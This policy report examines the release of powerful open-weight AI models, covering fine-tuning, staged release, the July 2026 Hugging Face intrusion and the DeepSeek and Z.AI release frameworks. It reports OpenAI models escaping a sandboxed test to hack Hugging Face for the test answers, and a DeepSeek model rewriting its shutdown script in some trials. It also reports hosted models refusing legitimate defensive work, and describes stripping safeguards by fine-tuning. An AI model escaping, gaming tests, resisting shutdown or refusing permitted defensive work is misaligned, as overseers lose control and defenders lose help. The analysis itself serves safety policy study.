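# Releasing powerful open-weight AI models: safety conditions, societal preparation and the time available

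## What changes when model weights are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Most of the capable ones now come from Chinese developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. People can use a closed model, like Anthropic's Claude models, only through a service its developer controls, such as a chatbot website or a paid connection for other software. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether the most capable models should be released with open weights. Such models may help people break into computer networks or develop biological weapons, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

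### Weights, openness and fine-tuning

A language model is a large arithmetic procedure that turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly to make the predictions better. When training ends, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and they can be stored in a set of files. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the files costs almost nothing.

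These models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Fully open-source AI comes with the training data and training code as well as the weights, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share all of it. Meta's Llama models have public weights, but Meta withheld the training code and attached a restrictive licence. Someone who has only the weights can run and modify a model but can't retrace how it was made. Bengio and colleagues describe several steps between fully closed and fully open models, including services that let customers adapt a model while it stays on the developer's machines. For misuse, the step that matters is publishing the weights, whatever else is released with them, although laws define open models in their own ways.

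Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or skills. It adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training but uses far fewer examples, so it needs much less computing power. Developers fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. They also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals are patterns in the weights, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can train them away. This takes little expertise or money, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced open-weight models are already on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, cites findings that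 fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also erode a model's safeguards by accident.

### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that its developer controls, which gives the developer most of its power over misuse. One thing the developer can do is monitor the requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. An open-weight model may run on a laptop, a company's own machines or a rented cloud server, and by default its developer sees none of the requests. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that firms specialising in hosting open models know which ones they are running, and a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them.

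The developer of a hosted model can require users to identify themselves and can block their accounts at any time. It loses this control over people who download the weights, because it can't monitor their use and they don't need an account. The developer can write a licence that forbids harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce and that malicious users can ignore them.

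Hosted services also run separate programs that check requests and answers, and some add a hidden mark to what the model generates. These filters are not part of the weights, so even if a developer publishes them with the model, whoever runs a copy decides whether to use them. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix a flaw for everyone at once, as the operator of a closed model can. It can only publish a better version and hope that people adopt it. Products built on the flawed version keep the flaw until their makers update them.

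Developers can also recall and repair a model whose weights they have not released. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw should not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Fable 5 came back after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had by then added new safeguards against cyber misuse.

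In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model, and copies soon spread widely online. Removing a model from the main sharing sites deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

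Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because nobody can close a model once its weights are released. When the danger is uncertain, waiting therefore has value, since the developer can still release the weights later. Closed models also carry risks. Anthropic concedes that no provider can currently stop every jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Thieves could steal closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But the developer of a closed model can respond to mistakes it discovers after deployment, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to be right before release.

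### What users gain

In the Fable episode, customers who had built their work around the model lost access to it in an evening because of an order addressed to someone else. A firm with its own copy of an open-weight model does not face that risk. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts stable access among the main benefits of running a model locally, along with the certainty that the version will not change without notice.

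Open weights also help protect privacy, because a hospital or a bank can use a local model on confidential records, and fine-tune it on them, without sending them to an outside company. Users can set their own rules for what the model will do, instead of following one policy that a closed developer sets for everybody. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models function internally. Having the weights also lets scientists repeat earlier experiments, which they cannot do when closed developers retire old models, as they regularly do. However, the weights do not reveal the training data, so an outsider cannot easily check whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in that data.

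People who have the files also need hardware that can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines costs less upfront, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. Hardware requirements limit attackers as well as honest users, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest models to come mainly from groups with money and technical skill.

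### Marginal risk and societal resilience

How to weigh these gains against the lost controls depends on how much danger a particular release adds. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, an open-weight model that can recite biological facts from Wikipedia has almost no marginal risk in that respect, because anyone can read Wikipedia. An open image model that people can fine-tune to produce fake sexual pictures of a specific person has a higher marginal risk, because making such pictures with photo-editing software took skill, a closed service can at least try to block them, and the open tools run on a phone.

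Kapoor and colleagues propose that analysts estimate marginal risk by naming the threat and the likely attacker, describing the risk and defences that exist without open models, and only then presenting evidence of what open models add. Analysts should also assess how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they stress that this does not make those studies wrong. Their own estimates also go out of date. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have become far more capable since. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from internal testing and carried out an autonomous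 cyberattack on Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

If analysts compare each release with whatever is already public, every release raises the baseline for the next one. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases which look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large one. For example, ten hypothetical releases that each raised a risk by 5 per cent over the previous level would together raise it by about 63 per cent. Marginal risk is also not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against harms and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

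The same weights can be more dangerous in one country than in another, because the danger depends partly on a country's defences. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harms caused with AI. Against cyberattacks, it consists of ordinary measures: second login checks that keep intruders out, networks divided so that an infection stays in one part, offline backups for rebuilding systems, and incident reports that help others prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats this kind of adaptation as a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do. However, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

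### The preparation window

Making backups, repairing networks and stockpiling vaccines all take time. The preparation window is the time available for this work, from when a dangerous capability first appears to when it becomes freely available.

1. A capability appears in a closed model, and at first perhaps only its developer knows.
2. Defenders learn of it, from published tests, a private warning or early access to the model.
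3. An open-weight model matches the capability, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without safeguards.
4. Ordinary users can run it, because smaller models have caught up or hardware has become cheaper.

Defenders have time to prepare while open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but they can use only the part that is left once they know what is coming. A well-funded attacker can use the new capabilities as soon as an open-weight model catches up, but an amateur with a home computer may have to wait longer. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills in July 2026.

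Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes nearly the same interval, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", and explains why it ends. The cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. By her account, a capability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents, and that better forecasting could lengthen it by letting defenders start preparing before a capability arrives. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may still be too short. She adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new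 release.

### GPT-2: time as a policy tool

OpenAI tried to create such an interval on purpose in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November, 264 days after the announcement. Staged release means opening access in steps like these and using the time between them to look for problems.

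*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of how it used the time. Under agreements with OpenAI, Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might exploit the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output, and the University of Oregon examined its biases. In May OpenAI published sample text from all four versions so that others could train detectors. Its staff also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and no sign of large-scale misuse. They admitted that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

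It is unclear what the delay achieved, because the absence of visible misuse could equally mean that it worked or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI did not control the timing alone. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publication after talking to researchers, but the Brown group published a similar model in August, partly to show that this was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

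### Three questions and four positions

Anyone deciding on a powerful open-weight release faces three questions: what to require of the developer before the weights are released, how to prepare society for the misuse that may follow, and how to keep rules and defences up to date with what models can do. People who have studied these questions closely hold four broad positions.

- Supporters of open release, including the companies behind a July 2026 open letter on the importance of open-weight models, believe that public weights do more for defenders, researchers and competition than for attackers.
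- Others, Tse and colleagues among them, accept the release of highly capable models only after the developer has tested for dangerous abilities, against stricter limits than a closed model would need.
- Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose argument Toner sets out in order to oppose it, want to keep models that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious users indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards.
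- Toner herself expects dangerous capabilities to spread sooner or later, and would put most of the effort into strengthening society's defences before they do.

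## The case that open release strengthens defence

Supporters of open release expect attackers to get advanced AI anyway, so they want hospitals, software maintainers and small companies to be able to run it on their own machines for defence. They also argue that public weights let outsiders examine a model for faults and prevent a small group of firms or governments from deciding who may use it.

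The best-known statement of this view is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July 2026. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security firm CrowdStrike. It appeared eight days after the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, while US officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese models. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a ban and ask the government to widen access to computing power and pay for shared testing tools. By 3 August the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had passed 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

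Nvidia also brought together more than a hundred companies and organisations in the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists some of the first contributions, including Nvidia software that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace, and a Hugging Face file format that stores weights without letting hidden code run when someone opens the file. Most of these tools would be useful even if nobody published another frontier model, so they are only weakly relevant to whether such models should be released.

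### What the supporters stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and Fortune (2026) points out that capable, widely available models bring it more customers. Mistral and Hugging Face have built their businesses around open models. Meta has long done the same with Llama, but released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers and can earn money from both open and closed models. Security companies have products to sell. Elastic, for example, which joined the alliance, used its announcement to present its own tools as suited to the alliance's mission.

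The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found this defence surprising. Developers of open models can use distillation to catch up with closed ones, so some signatories have a direct interest in keeping it legal. The interests of OpenAI and Google are less clear, since both still depend on selling access to closed models.

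Anthropic's refusal to sign also suits its business. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer. Companies on both sides stand to gain financially from their positions, so those positions are poor evidence about safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

The alliance's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their refusals reduced, in a supposedly sealed environment. The models found an unknown flaw in software there, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible,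 and OpenAI came forward five days later.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion from the defenders' side. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts connected several suspicious signals and raised the alarm. The team then wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading closed models, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

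The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai had released the month before, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. By their account, this took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the sensitive material left the company.

The episode is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that running a model on the defender's own machines avoids this problem. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the attack, used the cybersecurity training site SANS to advise security teams to test a suitable open-weight model before they need one. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have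 left Hugging Face with only the American ones it had already tried.

We don't know whether GLM 5.2 did the work better than a closed model would have, because nobody gave the same records to a closed model with its safeguards relaxed. Commey notes that nobody measured how often the hosted models refused, how long an exemption would have taken or how much GLM 5.2 contributed to the result. Nvidia credits the model with helping to contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face mentions using it only to analyse the log. The incident also cannot show that public weights make defence stronger overall, since it involved one company with unusual expertise and plenty of hardware.

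A closed model might have worked if its provider had approved Hugging Face's team in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the breach. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". That is an advantage during an attack, although a developer could also provide it by licensing a private copy to defenders without publishing the weights. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

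*Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. It found that a safety-focused model refused 19.5 per cent of the requests, a frontier model 10.2 per cent and an open-source model 6.6 per cent. Vocabulary seemed to affect refusals, as the models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of requests with the same meaning but without such words. Three models are too few to separate the effect of openness from other differences in training, and a lower refusal rate does not mean better answers. However, users could in principle fine-tune the open model to remove its remaining refusals.

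### Checking developers' claims

Open weights let researchers check a developer's claims as well as study how the model works inside. An independent laboratory can repeat the developer's safety tests on exactly the same model and fine-tune it to see how easily its refusals can be removed. Testers of a closed model see only what the service returns, and the developer can change the model or its filters between tests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

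The signatories compare this to open-source software, which they say has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy, but the comparison holds only in part. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send in a correction, which users receive with their next update. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. Outsiders find most faults by trial, and a repaired version does not replace the copies people already have. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, which are flaws planted for later use. A buyer who has the weights can look for a backdoor but may not find it.

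Researchers can also do much of this work on models well behind the frontier, or under a confidential agreement that gives them a closed model's weights. But results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones, and a developer that grants confidential access chooses its own inspectors. Open release takes that choice away from the developer, which is probably the strongest part of the argument from scrutiny.

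### Spreading power, and where restricted users go

The signatories warn that if most of an economy runs on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 in June, shortly before their warning, was an example. Countries that cannot train their own models are more dependent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. A country with neither chips nor money can still download a small open-weight model and adapt it to its own languages and institutions.

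Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that closing access moves risk more than it reduces it, because people who lose a model find other ways to use AI. Some turn to tools their employers have forbidden, some buy smuggled chips, and others go to foreign providers outside Western rules. Activity that could be partly audited then continues where hardly anyone can see it. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

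These cases show people evading controls, but one concerns hardware and the other office rules, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a developer kept a dangerous model's weights private. They also leave out the people whom a restriction stops. And an open-weight model on a laptop is also out of sight, as Gomes acknowledges.

Gomes would therefore pair openness with controls built into chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and regularly report their compliance with the rules, and the most capable models would run only on approved installations. Older chips would keep working for years without these controls, and Gomes warns that governments could misuse the controls for surveillance. The approval requirement would also mean that not everyone could download and use the most capable models, so for those models the proposal comes close to the restriction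 Gomes criticises. Gomes does accept that limiting access can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme.

Chinese open-weight models are spreading whatever the United States does, and Hedlin argues that closed American models cannot displace them because open ones are often cheaper and let companies keep their data at home. He wants the United States to develop safer open models instead, using its large share of the world's computing power to work out how to remove dangerous abilities and build in guardrails that are hard to strip. It could then share those methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two governments would agree more easily on common standards for frontier open models if both countries had such models.

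Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Agencies would favour secure American open models where they need to customise a model or host it themselves, and closed developers would sell open-model developers the right to distil their models. However, an attacker can choose the least protected model available. A safer American model would change what most companies run, but a more dangerous Chinese model would still be online. For the plan to work, Chinese developers would therefore have to adopt the safeguards too, and the safeguards would have to survive deliberate modification.

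### Attackers get the same tools

Attackers can download any open model that defenders can. Delangue replies that attackers already use AI agents and "obviously don't respect any guardrails", so restrictions mostly hinder defenders. Gomes adds that closed models are vulnerable too, since researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. However, OpenAI could at least monitor that service or shut it down.

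How much an open release helps attackers depends on who they are. A state or a well-funded criminal group may gain little, because it may already be able to steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival model. An amateur has fewer alternatives and may gain a great deal. Commey includes this difference in a formal model of who benefits from release.

Whether open release strengthens defence also depends on the kind of attack. The signatories and the alliance argue almost entirely from cybersecurity, where both sides work with software and a defender can search for flaws before an attacker does. In biology, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences would take years. He wants developers to test sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, but does not ask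 for a ban on open weights. Supporters of openness have not offered a comparable account of how public weights would help defenders in biology.

### A download is not yet a defence

Commey objects more simply that additional users improve protection only once they put a model to work. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, somebody still has to check the fix, distribute it and install it. Many defenders cannot run the strongest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so a small hospital could not run it in its own server room.

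Supporters can answer that the number of defenders matters. Volunteers and local companies look after software that no central security team knows well, in many languages and legal systems, and Commey agrees that they can cover cases that extra copies of one defensive routine would miss. Smaller organisations could also pay a specialist to run an open model for them. Hugging Face went from a blocked request to a finished analysis within days, but it already had the engineers and the machines. Commey lists the time other defenders would need to turn access into working protection as unmeasured.

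## The case for release only after safety has been shown

Some people who value open weights still want developers to test each model first and publish it only if the results are good enough. They reason that a general argument for openness cannot show whether a particular model would help attackers more than it helps everyone else. Two leading Chinese developers, Z.AI and DeepSeek, put versions of this position in writing at the end of 2026.

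Without shared rules, each developer decides alone what counts as safe enough. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes examples from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in May 2025, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capability, and anyone could download it. The index did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous than the comparison suggests, but no common test existed to check this. In July, OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model, citing safety concerns, under an internal procedure that no outsider supervised.

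### Tiers of access

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers open a model only as far as the evidence for its safety allows. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives medical data to approved scientists who agree to keep it secure. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. If even this limited access is too risky, the developer would keep the model private.

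Restricted downloads are the weak part of this plan. A researcher who has the files can copy them, and one leak, like Stable Diffusion's in 2022, makes a restricted release public. A sandbox avoids this problem, but the developer has to keep paying for servers and staff.

Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set the thresholds and publish the test methods. They would prefer formal international standards but expect those to take too long. The developer would then present a safety case, in which it makes a precise claim, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on this format. For example, a developer might claim that its weights would not enable an untrained person to produce a chemical weapon. It would present tests of the model with its safeguards removed,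 and argue that the model consistently fails at a step that an untrained person could not complete alone. A reviewer can challenge the claim, the tests or the argument separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the model is safe.

The institutes would need help from chemists, biologists and infrastructure specialists. They could also work with security agencies, using classified information to design tests and passing on guidance without the sensitive details. The proposal covers who should decide and what kind of evidence they should see, but leaves the institutes to set the thresholds.

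### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues go further into how a developer might set a threshold. Their framework of November 2026, written by Z.AI and Concordia AI, starts from red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early signs that a model needs stronger safeguards. Both come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The new one applies only to models near the frontier in some dangerous field, so that most open models avoid the extra work. It asks developers to consider four things together:

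- The **deployment environment** is where people will run the model and under what rules. An open-weight model could end up in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated private project.
- The **threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Malicious users range from people with ready-made jailbreaks to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer. Accidents and faults in the model itself also count.
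- The **enabling capability** is what the model could do without its safeguards, especially where it supplies a skill the attacker lacks.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

Developers should account for amateurs who cannot strip out safeguards themselves, because these users can download uncensored variants that more skilled people have published.

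The threshold also has to be lower for an open-weight model because the developer has to consider what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. A developer can judge a closed model by how it behaves in the finished service, with filters and monitoring in place. Suppose a regulator scored how much a model helps an attacker and accepted at most 60 out of 100. A closed model that scores 80 without safeguards might score only 40 in the service and pass. A less capable open model that scores 50 as published might score 70 after a capable team has fine-tuned it, and fail. These scores are invented, and Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be.

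### A threshold that moves with society's defences

In this framework, the first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one place or year and unacceptable in another. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is less dangerous where hospitals install fixes within days than where they take months. One that helps people design pathogens is less dangerous where companies must check orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can make later releases safer by improving defences, even if the models stay the same.

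The idea is sensible but hard to apply to open weights, because the files reach every country at once. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but an open release reaches many societies, and the framework does not specify whose resilience should count. A developer that considered only its own country's defences would impose risks on less prepared countries, while one that waited for the least prepared country might never release the model.

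Nobody has a good measure of resilience either. Open release may strengthen defences, but a developer deciding whether to publish has to guess by how much and how quickly. Tse and colleagues ask for one overall judgement on the four dimensions, with no separate pass mark for each, so a developer could let an optimistic view of society's defences outweigh worrying test results.

The judgement puts a model in one of three zones:

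- In the **green zone**, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip out the safeguards. The developer publishes the weights with proper documentation and watches for reports of problems.
- In the **yellow zone**, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can open access in stages, limit it to vetted researchers, or host the model while it continues to assess the weights.
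- In the **red zone**, the model crosses a red line and the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

A developer that discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone has to rely on hosting platforms and defenders to limit the damage.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI had already used a staged release for its model GLM-5.3, which it described in a statement of 14 August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

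Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, had published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* two weeks earlier, on 31 July. Tse and colleagues cite it in support of staged release, which lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt a model at each step. Publishing the weights is the last step and the only irreversible one, so it needs stronger evidence than the earlier steps.

The release of GLM-5.3 shows that a commercial developer can have its model tested by outsiders and still release it openly. It is weaker evidence that the testing could have stopped the release. The account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write, and it omits what the testing partners found and which results would have kept the weights private. A regulator would need to know both before relying on staged release.

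### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company says it remains committed to open weights, which it mostly releases under the MIT licence, a standard licence with very few restrictions. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company now decides separately whether to host a model and whether to release its weights, so a model that qualifies for its website and paid service may not qualify for download.

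DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek asks in each domain what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. The model's tendencies matter less for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can change them by fine-tuning.

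DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models. It does this separately in each domain and ignores the overall ranking, since a model with average scores may still lead in one dangerous skill. The comparison produces one of three levels:

1. At **L1**, the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can host it and publish its weights after the usual safety assessment.
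2. At **L2**, the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek has to analyse how close it comes to the red lines and meet three further conditions before publishing the weights.
3. At **L3**, the model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek cannot publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which the company documents internally.

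程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release, complete tests without external filters, and consider a staged release. It also needs explicit approval from its AI ethics committee, which must approve weights at L3 too. For every risk, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the risk this release adds, and the risk accumulated over successive releases.

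If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release. It can pause it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

A recent evaluation shows why tests without filters matter. Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 at the company's request and published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's filters, against 12 per cent with them. Testing only the hosted service would have produced the lower figure. Concordia's own framework leaves loss of control out of the risks it examines, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is only one test, but it suggests that losing the filters can affect this risk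 too.

Switching off the filters leaves the model's refusal training in place, so DeepSeek's test, as press accounts describe it, shows what an ordinary user could do with the downloaded model. A skilled team may be able to do much more. Tse and colleagues ask for a harder test, in which evaluators modify the weights as a capable attacker would.

### One model under both schemes

A new model could be average overall but better at hacking than anything else available. The table gives invented scores for such a model in DeepSeek's four domains, as if each domain had a single reliable test.

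| Risk domain | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | DeepSeek's level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 78 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 80 | 40 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 50 | L2 |

Whether DeepSeek can publish the weights depends on the L3 result in cyberattacks, even if the model is harmless in biology. DeepSeek could still approve a hosted version with filters and monitoring. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the model stays a safe distance below the red line for cyberattacks, and the ethics committee would have to agree. A model that leads the field could still be published, because even the best model may be unable to cause a catastrophe. If the margin is too small, DeepSeek could remove some of the model's hacking skill, but that would make it much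 less useful to defenders.

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework would also cover this model, because it is at the frontier in one dangerous field. Since it exceeds the best closed models there, it would need the most intensive evaluation before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring after release. Evaluators would fine-tune it to see how good at hacking it could become. The developer would then judge whether society could cope. If software maintainers needed three months to repair the flaws that the model can find, the developer might put it in the yellow zone and let vetted defenders use a hosted version in the meantime. If the model crossed a red line, the developer would suspend the release.

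Both schemes could permit publication a year later, but for different reasons. Under Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, the model could become acceptable because maintainers had repaired the flaws. Under DeepSeek's policy, it would drop to L2 once closed models had overtaken it, and to L1 once a rival had published stronger weights, even if nobody had repaired the flaws. At L1 it would no longer need the red-line analysis. DeepSeek's comparison is easier to make than an assessment of a whole society, but it mainly measures what other developers have done.

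### What a regulator could require

All these schemes are voluntary. A later section discusses whether governments could enforce them. Together they contain most of what a regulator might ask for. Where a scheme specifies no outside checker or no consequence, the table adds the missing item, marked as a suggestion.

| What the developer shows | Who checks it | What failure triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
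| How the model compares with the best open and closed models in each risk domain | Evaluators independent of the release team | A higher level with stricter conditions | DeepSeek's policy |
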